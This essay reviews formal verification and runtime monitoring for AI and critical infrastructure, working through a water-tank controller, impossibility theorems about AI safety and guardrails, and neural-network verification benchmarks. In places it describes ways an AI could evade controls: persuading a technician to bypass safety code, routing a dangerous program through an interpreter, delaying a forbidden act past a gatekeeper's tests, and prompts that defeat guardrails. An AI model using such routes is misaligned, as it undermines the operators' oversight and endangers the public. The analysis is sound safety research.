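# Formal verification and continuous monitoring of advanced AI and critical infrastructure: what can be proved, what can be watched, and what neither covers

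## What a proof shows and what a monitor shows

Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that every behaviour of a mathematically described system satisfies a stated property. The field took shape in the 1980s around computer hardware and software, and engineers have since applied its methods to chips, operating systems, railway control and aircraft collision avoidance. In runtime monitoring, a program called a runtime monitor observes the running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when a stated condition fails.

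Both techniques now appear in proposals for controlling advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) must be proved safe, because even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) called for quantitative guarantees relative to a mathematical model of the world, because testers can miss serious flaws.

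### The parts of a verification claim

Suppose a town stores its water in a tank whose level must never pass 10 metres. A learned controller, a small neural network trained on records of past operation, reads the level once a minute and opens or shuts the inlet valve. The network's commands are hard to predict, so the engineers add a few lines of ordinary code that override it and hold the valve shut whenever the reading is above 9.8 metres. Tanks like this are a standard exercise in formal verification. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) has one in which the controller picks a new flow at fixed intervals, and *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) has one with a pump that switches on and off. The second proof is written in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks each step of a proof written by a person.

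A claim to have verified the tank has five parts:

- A description of the system. The water can rise only while the valve is open, and the valve moves at once. The network appears as a source of arbitrary commands, so the description covers anything it might do. The part that deals with the environment, and with how the system's actions change it, is the world model.
- A specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here the level must be at most 10 metres at all times.
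- Assumptions about the environment. The important one is a maximum inflow: with the valve open, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute.
- A proof that the specification follows from the description and the assumptions.
- A checker, the program that goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write such a claim as A → [α\*] S. A is the assumptions and starting conditions, α is one round of control followed by physical change, and S is the specification. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after all runs".

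The proof for the tank is short. The level h is at most 10 metres at the start. Suppose h ≤ 10 at the start of a round. If the valve is shut, the level does not rise. If it is open, h was at most 9.8 at the reading, and t minutes later, where t ≤ 1, it is at most 9.8 + 0.2t ≤ 10. So h ≤ 10 holds throughout the round and at the start of the next, and by induction in every later round.

A statement that stays true through each round in this way is an invariant. The tank is an unusually easy case because its specification is itself an invariant. This is not so for a car that must stay at least one foot from the car in front, because a fast car with a gap of just over a foot satisfies the specification now but will violate it in a moment. The engineer then has to find a stronger invariant that relates the gap to the stopping distance, and in hard cases finding it takes much of the work.

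A verifier is a program that proves a property or checks a proof of it. It is sound if it never accepts an unsafe system, and complete if it accepts every safe one. Soundness alone is not enough, since a verifier that rejected every system would be sound but useless. Finding a proof can take person-years, but checking one takes little work. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker of 300 lines of Python, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives under 2,000 lines for the critical core of KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine computation with physics. The size matters because the checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on without proving: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and the hardware.

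### All cases against a sample of cases

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many possible inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. So the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra slightly overstated the case when he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Testing every case is not feasible for the tank. If we round the inflow to the nearest centimetre per minute, it has 21 possible values between 0 and 0.2 metres. An hour of operation then has 21^60 possible inflow histories, about 2 × 10^79, even with the starting level and the network's commands fixed. The induction above covers all of these histories in a few lines, and those with unrounded inflows too, because its argument applies to any round.

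Tests can support statistical conclusions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference holds only while road conditions stay the same, and would no longer apply if other drivers learned to bully cautious autonomous cars. Tests are even less reliable against adversaries, who look for inputs the testers missed. In another example from the same paper, users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

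Still, a test has one advantage over a proof, which is that it runs on the real system. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof as a mechanised deductive argument about a formal model. Only observation can connect that model to the deployed system, so a proof alone cannot show that the deployed system is secure. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009), who verified the operating-system kernel seL4, called complete formal verification the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors. In the same abstract, they said they had assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct.

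### When an assumption fails

Now suppose the pressure in the supply main surges, so that an open valve raises the level by 0.5 metres a minute. At a reading of 9.8 metres the code permits an open valve, and a minute later the level is 10.3 metres and the tank has overflowed. The theorem is still true, because it has the form "if the inflow stays under the maximum, the level stays under 10 metres", and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. It therefore gives no bound on the level during the surge, not even a weaker one.

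The maximum inflow is stated explicitly, but other assumptions are implicit in the description and easy to miss: the sensor is exact, the valve shuts instantly, and rain does not fall into the tank. Murray and van Oorschot describe how an omission of this kind affected the seL4 kernel. In November 2012 a team finished a proof, which had taken 3.5 person-years, that the kernel could prevent unwanted flows of information between partitions. In their write-up they warned that the proof could miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a channel on the same processor platform they had used for the proof. The kernel did not clear a small item of state when it switched between programs, and the hardware model had omitted that item.

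Platzer makes the same point by joking that if you rename the file for a verified model of a bouncing ball "car" and run the proof again, no car becomes safer. The proof shows only that the controller works within the model, so someone still has to show that the model is the right one.

A proof that rests on assumptions is still useful, because engineers can use the list of assumptions to decide where to look. Murray and van Oorschot quote the view that the value of a formal guarantee lies in concentrating the remaining doubt in those assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is such a list, with entries for about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and hardware that behaves as specified. Attempting a proof can also expose a flaw. *HyPLC* (2019) describes translating control code from a water-treatment testbed into a mathematical model and using KeYmaera X to show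 that the code was unsafe. The researchers then restricted the flow rates by changing the conditions under which the controller acts, and the proof succeeded. Engineers can also work backwards from the specification. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) does this for a tank with an alarm level, deriving the constraints that keep the water below the overflow level.

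### What a monitor adds

A monitor measures the real tank, with its real valve and the real surge in the main, but it covers only the executions that occur. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) defines runtime verification as checking whether one concrete execution belongs to the set that the property allows. A monitor that has run for a year without raising an alarm has shown only that nothing detectable went wrong in that year.

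The monitor's alarm has to come while a remedy is still possible. Mitsch and Platzer call it fundamentally flawed to monitor a physical system by checking the specification itself, which here would mean an alarm at 10 metres. A program that breaks a rule can sometimes stop and try something else, but a flood cannot be undone. If an operator needs ten minutes to reach a hand valve and the water rises 0.2 metres a minute, the alarm must sound at 8 metres or lower. With no operator in reach, a machine has to respond. It could be a fallback controller, a simple, verified controller that takes over when the monitor finds that the complex one may leave the safe region. If neither an operator nor a machine can respond, the monitor can only record the flood.

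A monitor can also check the proof's assumptions, and this is where the two techniques complement each other best. If the level rises 0.5 metres in a minute, the inflow has exceeded the assumed maximum and the operators know that their theorem no longer applies. Sensor error makes smaller violations harder to detect. If each reading may be off by 5 centimetres either way, two consecutive readings can differ by 0.3 metres when the true rise was only the permitted 0.2. The monitor therefore has to tolerate 0.3, and a true rise of 0.25 metres a minute can go undetected every minute. Mitsch and Platzer address this by keeping the history of measurements. After five minutes at that rate, the readings must show a total rise of at least 1.15 metres, while the assumption allows at most 1.10 even with sensor error, so the monitor detects the violation.

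For some conditions, such as whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, nobody has an inequality to check. The monitor may then be a trained classifier, which misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless ones. Two rates describe its performance: recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

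The tank's specification is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is an i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation, form an execution that is also outside P. Any violation is therefore visible after finitely many steps. Once the tank's level has passed 10 metres, the execution violates the specification whatever happens later.

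A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If P is a liveness property, every finite beginning α of an execution has some continuation β that puts the whole execution in P, so no finite beginning can rule P out. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Liveness matters because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things remarks. A controller that never opens the inlet valve will never flood the tank, but the town also needs the tank to refill eventually whenever it runs low.

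That requirement is hard to monitor because a monitor observes only a finite stretch of behaviour. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses three verdicts: definitely satisfied, definitely violated, and not yet decided. A monitor can find "the level never passes 10 metres" violated but never satisfied, and "the tank is full at least once" satisfied but never violated. It can reach neither verdict on the refill requirement, since a later refill or a later failure is always possible. Engineers get round this by adding a deadline. "Refills within six hours" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation when the six hours are up.

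In writing about AI, "safety" usually has a broader meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

### What "comprehensive" would mean

Taken literally, comprehensive verification and monitoring would cover every relevant component, harmful outcome and operating condition throughout the system's life. The tank proof covers only overflow. It doesn't cover contamination, a tank that runs dry, a broken sensor, an intruder operating the controls, or later replacement of the valve code. An operator who wanted to claim more would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

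For an AI system the candidates for proof and monitoring are these:

| Object | What a proof might establish | What a monitor might watch |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network | Small changes in a reading never flip the command | Inputs unlike those in training |
| The software around it | The valve code obeys its rule on every input | Crashes and forbidden operations |
| The identity of the running model | The protocol for checking identity resists forgery | Unannounced changes of model |
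| The AI's actions in a modelled world | No permitted command takes the level past 10 metres | Measurements that contradict the model |
| The use people make of the AI | Very little, until someone defines harm formally | Requests and answers that look harmful |

The setting in which the AI works determines how far down this table one can get. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, no specification, to 7, an encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. The tank's rule sits at level 3, hand-written rules for limited properties, and they describe work of this kind as routine in the design of automatic controllers. Level 6 consists of hand-written specifications of comprehensive safety properties. They illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts that only a very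 detailed model of the world could contain.

A narrow AI in a known plant can issue only a few commands, and engineers can write down the plant's physics. Much critical infrastructure (systems whose failure endangers life or the working of society, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications) contains plants of this sort. A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, may write text, run code and interact with anyone on any subject. Suppose the water company replaces its small network with a frontier model. The proof about the water level still holds, because it already allowed for arbitrary commands. But if the model can also send e-mail, it might persuade a technician to bypass the valve code. The proof does not cover this, because the tank's world model does not include technicians.

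## What mathematics rules out, and what it leaves possible

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything else a program might do. Since 2025 several researchers have used these results, along with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, to argue that nobody can fully verify advanced AI. Their theorems are narrower than their papers' titles suggest, and three of the papers draw conclusions that their proofs do not support.

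### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Turing's result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If a program D could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input, someone could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. It then loops forever if D's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is run on its own text, either answer from D is wrong, so no such D can exist.

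Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "The valve code never opens the valve at a reading above 9.8 metres" is a property of behaviour, because two programs that give the same commands for the same readings either both have it or both lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "The valve code has at most 100 lines", which anyone can check by counting.

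The proof turns the halting problem into a question about safety. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new valve program that, whatever the reading,

1. runs M on w and discards the result, and then
2. opens the valve.

If M never stops, the new program never reaches step 2, so it never opens the valve. If M stops, the new program opens the valve at every reading, including 9.9 metres. An algorithm that could recognise every safe valve program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

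The same argument works for any non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. If a program that loops forever on every input has the property, some other program q lacks it, and vice versa. Replacing step 2 with "run q on the reading" gives a program that behaves like q if M stops and like the endless loop if M does not. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide halting.

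*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to decide whether a program is safe. The program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century. They have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so any test of feasible length will find nothing wrong.

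### What a sound verifier can still do

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that stops with the right answer on every program. The standard reply is that engineers do not need one, because a verifier can reject any program it cannot prove safe. This makes the verifier sound but incomplete. A simple example is a scanner that accepts a program only if a forbidden instruction appears nowhere in its text. The scanner is fast and never accepts an unsafe program, but it rejects a safe program that contains the instruction in a branch that never runs. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel likewise accepts an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier has to attach a proof, and the recipient only has to check it.

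Pérez-Acle describes what such a gatekeeper needs using three sets of programs, O ⊆ A ⊆ P. P contains the programs that obey the rule, O those the gatekeeper must admit, and A those it admits. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper must admit every program that obeys the rule, then O equals P and Rice's theorem makes the task impossible. If the only programs it must admit are those written in a restricted style, the task may be easy.

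An incomplete verifier rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens on toy machines. The crude scan admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful sound methods decided 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, without error. These programs are tiny and he generated them mechanically, so the percentages do not carry over to real software.

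Engineers can also choose which programs to write. Undecidability applies to infinite families of questions, so it does not rule out an easy proof about a single program. The engineers who wrote the valve code know why it should work, and if a proof fails they can rewrite the code until one succeeds. Researchers verified the seL4 kernel without an algorithm that could verify arbitrary operating systems. Despite the title of their paper, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) accept that the safety of one given agent is a single proposition, which somebody might in principle prove.

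### Programs that contradict their verifier

Six recent papers claim limits of this kind for AI. Five circulated as preprints, and the sixth, on guardrails, has also appeared in a journal. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) found in an earlier survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, that some impossibility theorems were too specific to apply widely or rested on implicit assumptions. They still concluded that deductive results rule out any 100% guarantee of security. So it matters how each new paper defines "safe" and what it requires of a verifier.

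*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as the paper defines those terms. The system receives problems and either answers or abstains. It is safe if it never gives a false answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving any given problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

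Their proof is close to Turing's. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and let P be a program that runs A on P's own text. If A answers "always stops", P loops forever. Otherwise P stops at once. The answer "always stops" would be false, so a safe A never gives it, and P does stop. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can follow this argument to the correct answer, but A cannot give it. Retraining A to handle P does not help, because the same construction yields a new program for the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to randomised systems and to problems in planning and graph search.

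These definitions are far from what an engineer at the water company would want. "Safe" here means never wrong about mathematical questions, so a controller could meet that standard and still flood the tank. A system that can do everything else doesn't count as "AGI" if it fails to solve a single puzzle built from its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments may use looser definitions. Their theorem also doesn't rule out proving that A is safe. It assumes that A is safe and that people accept it as safe, which they may do because of a proof. The theorem shows that there are then some problems that a human can solve and A cannot.

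Pérez-Acle's own theorem is closer to engineering practice. A gatekeeper reads a program written by an AI assistant and must decide whether it may run. It has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and each verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", every violation has a certificate, namely the number of steps after which it occurs. Safety properties are defined by the same feature, that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. But no sound rulebook can certify all the programs that comply with the rule. For two other rules, that the output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer, sound rulebooks can certify neither all the compliant programs nor all the violating ones.

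For any sound rulebook, he also constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program never performs the operation. The program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the rulebook's checker.

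"Safe" here means that a specified event never happens, as it does for a tank engineer. Pérez-Acle notes that this definition is not a model of harm. The theorem rules out only a complete gatekeeper. Evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record of events can establish it. For example, such a record can show that a program "publishes a signed attestation before acting" but not that it "never leaks". The accompanying advice for rule writers is to require, where possible, something the program visibly does.

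Franco and Gershenson study an agent made of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs, which they call tools. They start from some dangerous program, which nobody need have identified, and count as dangerous every program that computes the same function. Their central example is an agent that runs a harmless tool and then, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. Whether the agent is unsafe depends on whether the tool halts, so no algorithm can settle it for every input. They also derive two results about filters placed between the model and the computer:

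- A finite blocklist always misses something, because anyone can rewrite a dangerous program in infinitely many ways that leave its function unchanged.
- An allowlist fails if it includes an interpreter, such as the one for Python, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

Both are useful warnings to people who build agents. But most engineers have an easier task than recognising a dangerous program in every form it can take. The valve code overrides a dangerous command without examining the program that produced it, and an operator can cut an interpreter off from the network and the valve without classifying the programs that run in it. The warning about groups is harder to address. Agents that are safe alone can behave unsafely together, so proving that each agent is safe does not prove that the group is.

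### Complexity and the guardrail proof

Two of the papers use a different classical result, Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Most long strings are similarly complex. Yet Chaitin showed that for any sound formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x.

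To see why, suppose a system could prove "K(x) > n" for some string x, where n is very large. Then someone could write a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes "K(x) > n" for some x, and prints that x. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. Because n is very large, the whole program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints x, so the statement the system proved is false.

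Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to a string x that records an AI system's input, its output and the policy in force. Let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, no fixed sound verifier can prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n", and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity.

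The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The statement that cannot be proved is "K(x) > n", and proving that an output complies with a policy does not require proving that statement. Suppose a record contains a year of noisy level readings, about half a million, and one valve command, and the policy requires the valve to be shut if the last reading is above 9.8 metres. The record may be extremely complex, but a checker can certify that it complies by comparing the last reading with the command. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, which is a reasonable design. But a fixed verifier would have to check those proofs, and his conclusion, if correct, would limit that verifier too.

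The most widely reported of these results is by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that any finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests, can be defeated by some prompt. The paper was published in May 2026 in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, which NIST describes as peer-reviewed. NIST announced that for any AI system, there is a prompt that can get it to ignore its rules, however hard that prompt may be to find.

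In the preprint, Vassilev defines a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify. He shows that for any checker there is a true statement about an unacceptable prompt x that has no such proof. His proof uses Chaitin's statement again, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", which concerns how complex the prompt is. A guardrail has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy, and the proof does not show that this is impossible. The broad claim also has simple counterexamples. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through, and neither does one that admits only twenty harmless questions from a fixed list.

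Vassilev states a second theorem for real systems, in which prompts have a maximum length. This limit makes the set of possible prompts finite, so a list of all the unacceptable ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. But he notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to go through all the strings that fit into a modern model's input.

Vassilev's practical conclusion may well still be right. A filter that has to let through useful requests in ordinary language, on any subject, faces endless paraphrases and disguises, and he cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. That evidence is experimental, though, and could change as defences improve. His advice does not depend on the theorem. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he recommends constantly searching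 for new attacks, updating the guardrails quickly and planning how to limit the damage, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

All of these results concern a program whose code stays the same. A proof about the valve code no longer applies once somebody changes that code, so an AI system that rewrote its own code would need a new proof for each new version.

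Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes self-modification as a function Φ that takes a program and returns its successor. He assumes that what the successor does depends only on what the present program does, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never answers anything is unsafe, and that its successor is too. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe, as opposed to one of each. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which is a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour.

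From this Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. He argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. His conclusion goes further than the theorem, and his own example contradicts that conclusion. In the example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers no input except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore predictably unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the present program is safe.

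A system can also keep its safety guarantee as it changes. Suppose an update gate installs a successor only if it comes with a safety proof that a fixed, sound checker accepts. If the original system is safe, by induction every later version is too. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not apply to this gate, because the gate never replaces a safe program with an unsafe one. He acknowledges that engineers can avoid the theorem by restricting the permitted changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

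That drawback may be serious. Some good updates will have no proof that anyone can find, and a system that installs an update before it is proved runs unverified in the meantime. Updates must also be unable to change the gate or the checker. If an update could replace the checker, the old checker would first have to prove the new one sound. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a checker based on such a system cannot prove the soundness of another one of equal strength.

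The tank avoids most of this trouble. Its operators can retrain the neural network every night without a new proof, because the existing one already allows for any command the network might give. They need a new proof only if they change the valve code. The valve code also supervises the network without predicting anything about it, so it doesn't fit Gumbau Mezquita's claim that an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, and therefore just as hard to verify. The claim may still be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything the system will do.

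### Completeness and feasibility

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about their behaviour is decidable, but finding the answer can take impractically long. Pérez-Acle considers programs that may run for at most T steps. A checker can find out whether such a program misbehaves by running it for T steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program could run the faster checker on its own text and then do the opposite of its verdict. For a machine with m bits of memory, T can be as large as 2^m, which is about 2 × 10^90 steps for only 300 bits. Franco and Gershenson likewise find that the safety of agents with bounded resources is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems quickly in all cases.

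These are worst cases, and they seem to be rare among programs not designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. A 128-step test run caught every unsafe program among those whose status he could settle. But an AI system trying to get past its gatekeeper could write a program that delays the forbidden operation until after the test. Such tricks don't work against a sound verifier, because it rejects any program it cannot prove safe. It may also reject many harmless programs, which makes it less useful.

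The theorems rule out a verifier that is both sound and complete for a language that can express every computation. Any fixed sound verifier will fail to verify some safe programs, and extending it will still leave others it can't verify. No company could therefore keep a promise to verify whatever AI system a customer brought in.

The theorems do not determine whether a particular design can be verified. The valve code and the Goldbach program are both a few lines long, but the first has a short proof and nobody knows whether the second is safe. Feasibility depends on whether someone can state the property, find a proof and pay for the work. The obstacle can be unrelated to Rice's theorem. For a large neural network, it is mainly the amount of computation required. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, it is that nobody has yet written down a statement to prove.

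## Proving properties of a neural network

A neural network always halts after a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so Rice's theorem does not rule out an algorithm that decides whether it has a given property.

To verify a network f, a researcher chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim is that f(x) is in Y for every x in X. In practice, verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

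For the water tank, X could be all readings from 9.8 to 10 metres and Y the single command "shut". A proof of this claim would make the override code redundant, but the engineers would need a new proof each time they retrained the network.

Most research is about a property called local robustness. The researcher takes one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and lets X contain every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value. Y contains the outputs that give the same class. A proof shows that no change within that limit can alter the classification, even if an attacker chooses the change, but it does not cover other photographs.

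### Bounds and cases

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function in verification research is relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such neurons can show why proving properties of a network is difficult. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let y = relu(x) + relu(−x), and suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5.

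Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, finds a range for each neuron in turn. Both neurons have outputs between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they cannot both output 1 at once, but the intervals do not record that both depend on the same x.

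Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. So the true maximum is 1 and the claim holds. Branch and bound automates this by computing bounds, splitting the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeating until it has settled every part or run out of time. Another exact approach is to write each neuron as a choice between two linear equations and pass the system to a constraint solver.

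Splitting can take a lot of computation. A neuron is undecided if its input is positive for some x in X and negative for others. Once we fix each undecided neuron as on or off, the network is linear and easy to check. But n undecided neurons have 2^n combinations of on and off, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Often most combinations are impossible. In the example above, no x turns both neurons on. But if each of n neurons has its own input between −1 and 1, all 2^n combinations occur.

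No known method avoids this growth on every network, and probably none exists. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced a solver called Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such neuron for each clause, plus some neurons that detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Some input makes all these neurons output 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which computer scientists have tried and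 failed to do since the 1970s.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A method called CROWN encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these, x cancels and y ≤ 1. CROWN therefore proves the claim without any split, because its bounds are functions of the original input and keep track of the shared x. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the values of λ that give the tightest bounds.

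Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. The function relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same range, but the best straight-line bound is 0.75. Splitting once at x = 0 proves the bound of 0.5. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and the function is 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5. The second neuron can still be on or off for x ≥ 0, but the proof works without splitting on it. Skipping such splits is how branch and bound can finish long before it has tried 2^n cases.

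Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, because loose bounds leave some true claims unproved. The looseness can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network between two graphics processors, they had to use interval bounds for some layers. The final bounds hardly changed for a two-layer network, but they changed by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and by up to 792 for a six-layer network. All of these bounds were still correct, but a bound that is off by hundreds is rarely useful.

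### Collision avoidance

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for avionics. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small networks. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs describing the intruder's position, heading and speed relative to the aircraft. It produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

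Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This rule specifies the system's behavior across a continuous range of encounters, so it is closer to what an engineer wants than robustness around a single photograph.

Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 claims. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per claim, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

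Verification is easier with only five inputs because a tool can split the input region into smaller boxes, which is infeasible for an image with 150,528 values. Each proof covers only one advisory. Proving that a series of them keeps two aircraft apart would also require a model of how the aircraft move and respond to the advisories.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020, and the organisers now run all of them on cloud hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 claims about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 claims (94%), proving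 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

That percentage depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the claims come from one set called safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without that set, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. Participants and other researchers proposed the benchmarks, and at least half the participants had to vote for a benchmark before it entered the main track, so the claims are not a random sample from networks in use. Some proposers removed claims that simple methods could prove, which makes those sets harder than average.

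The winner's results on seven of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per claim | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
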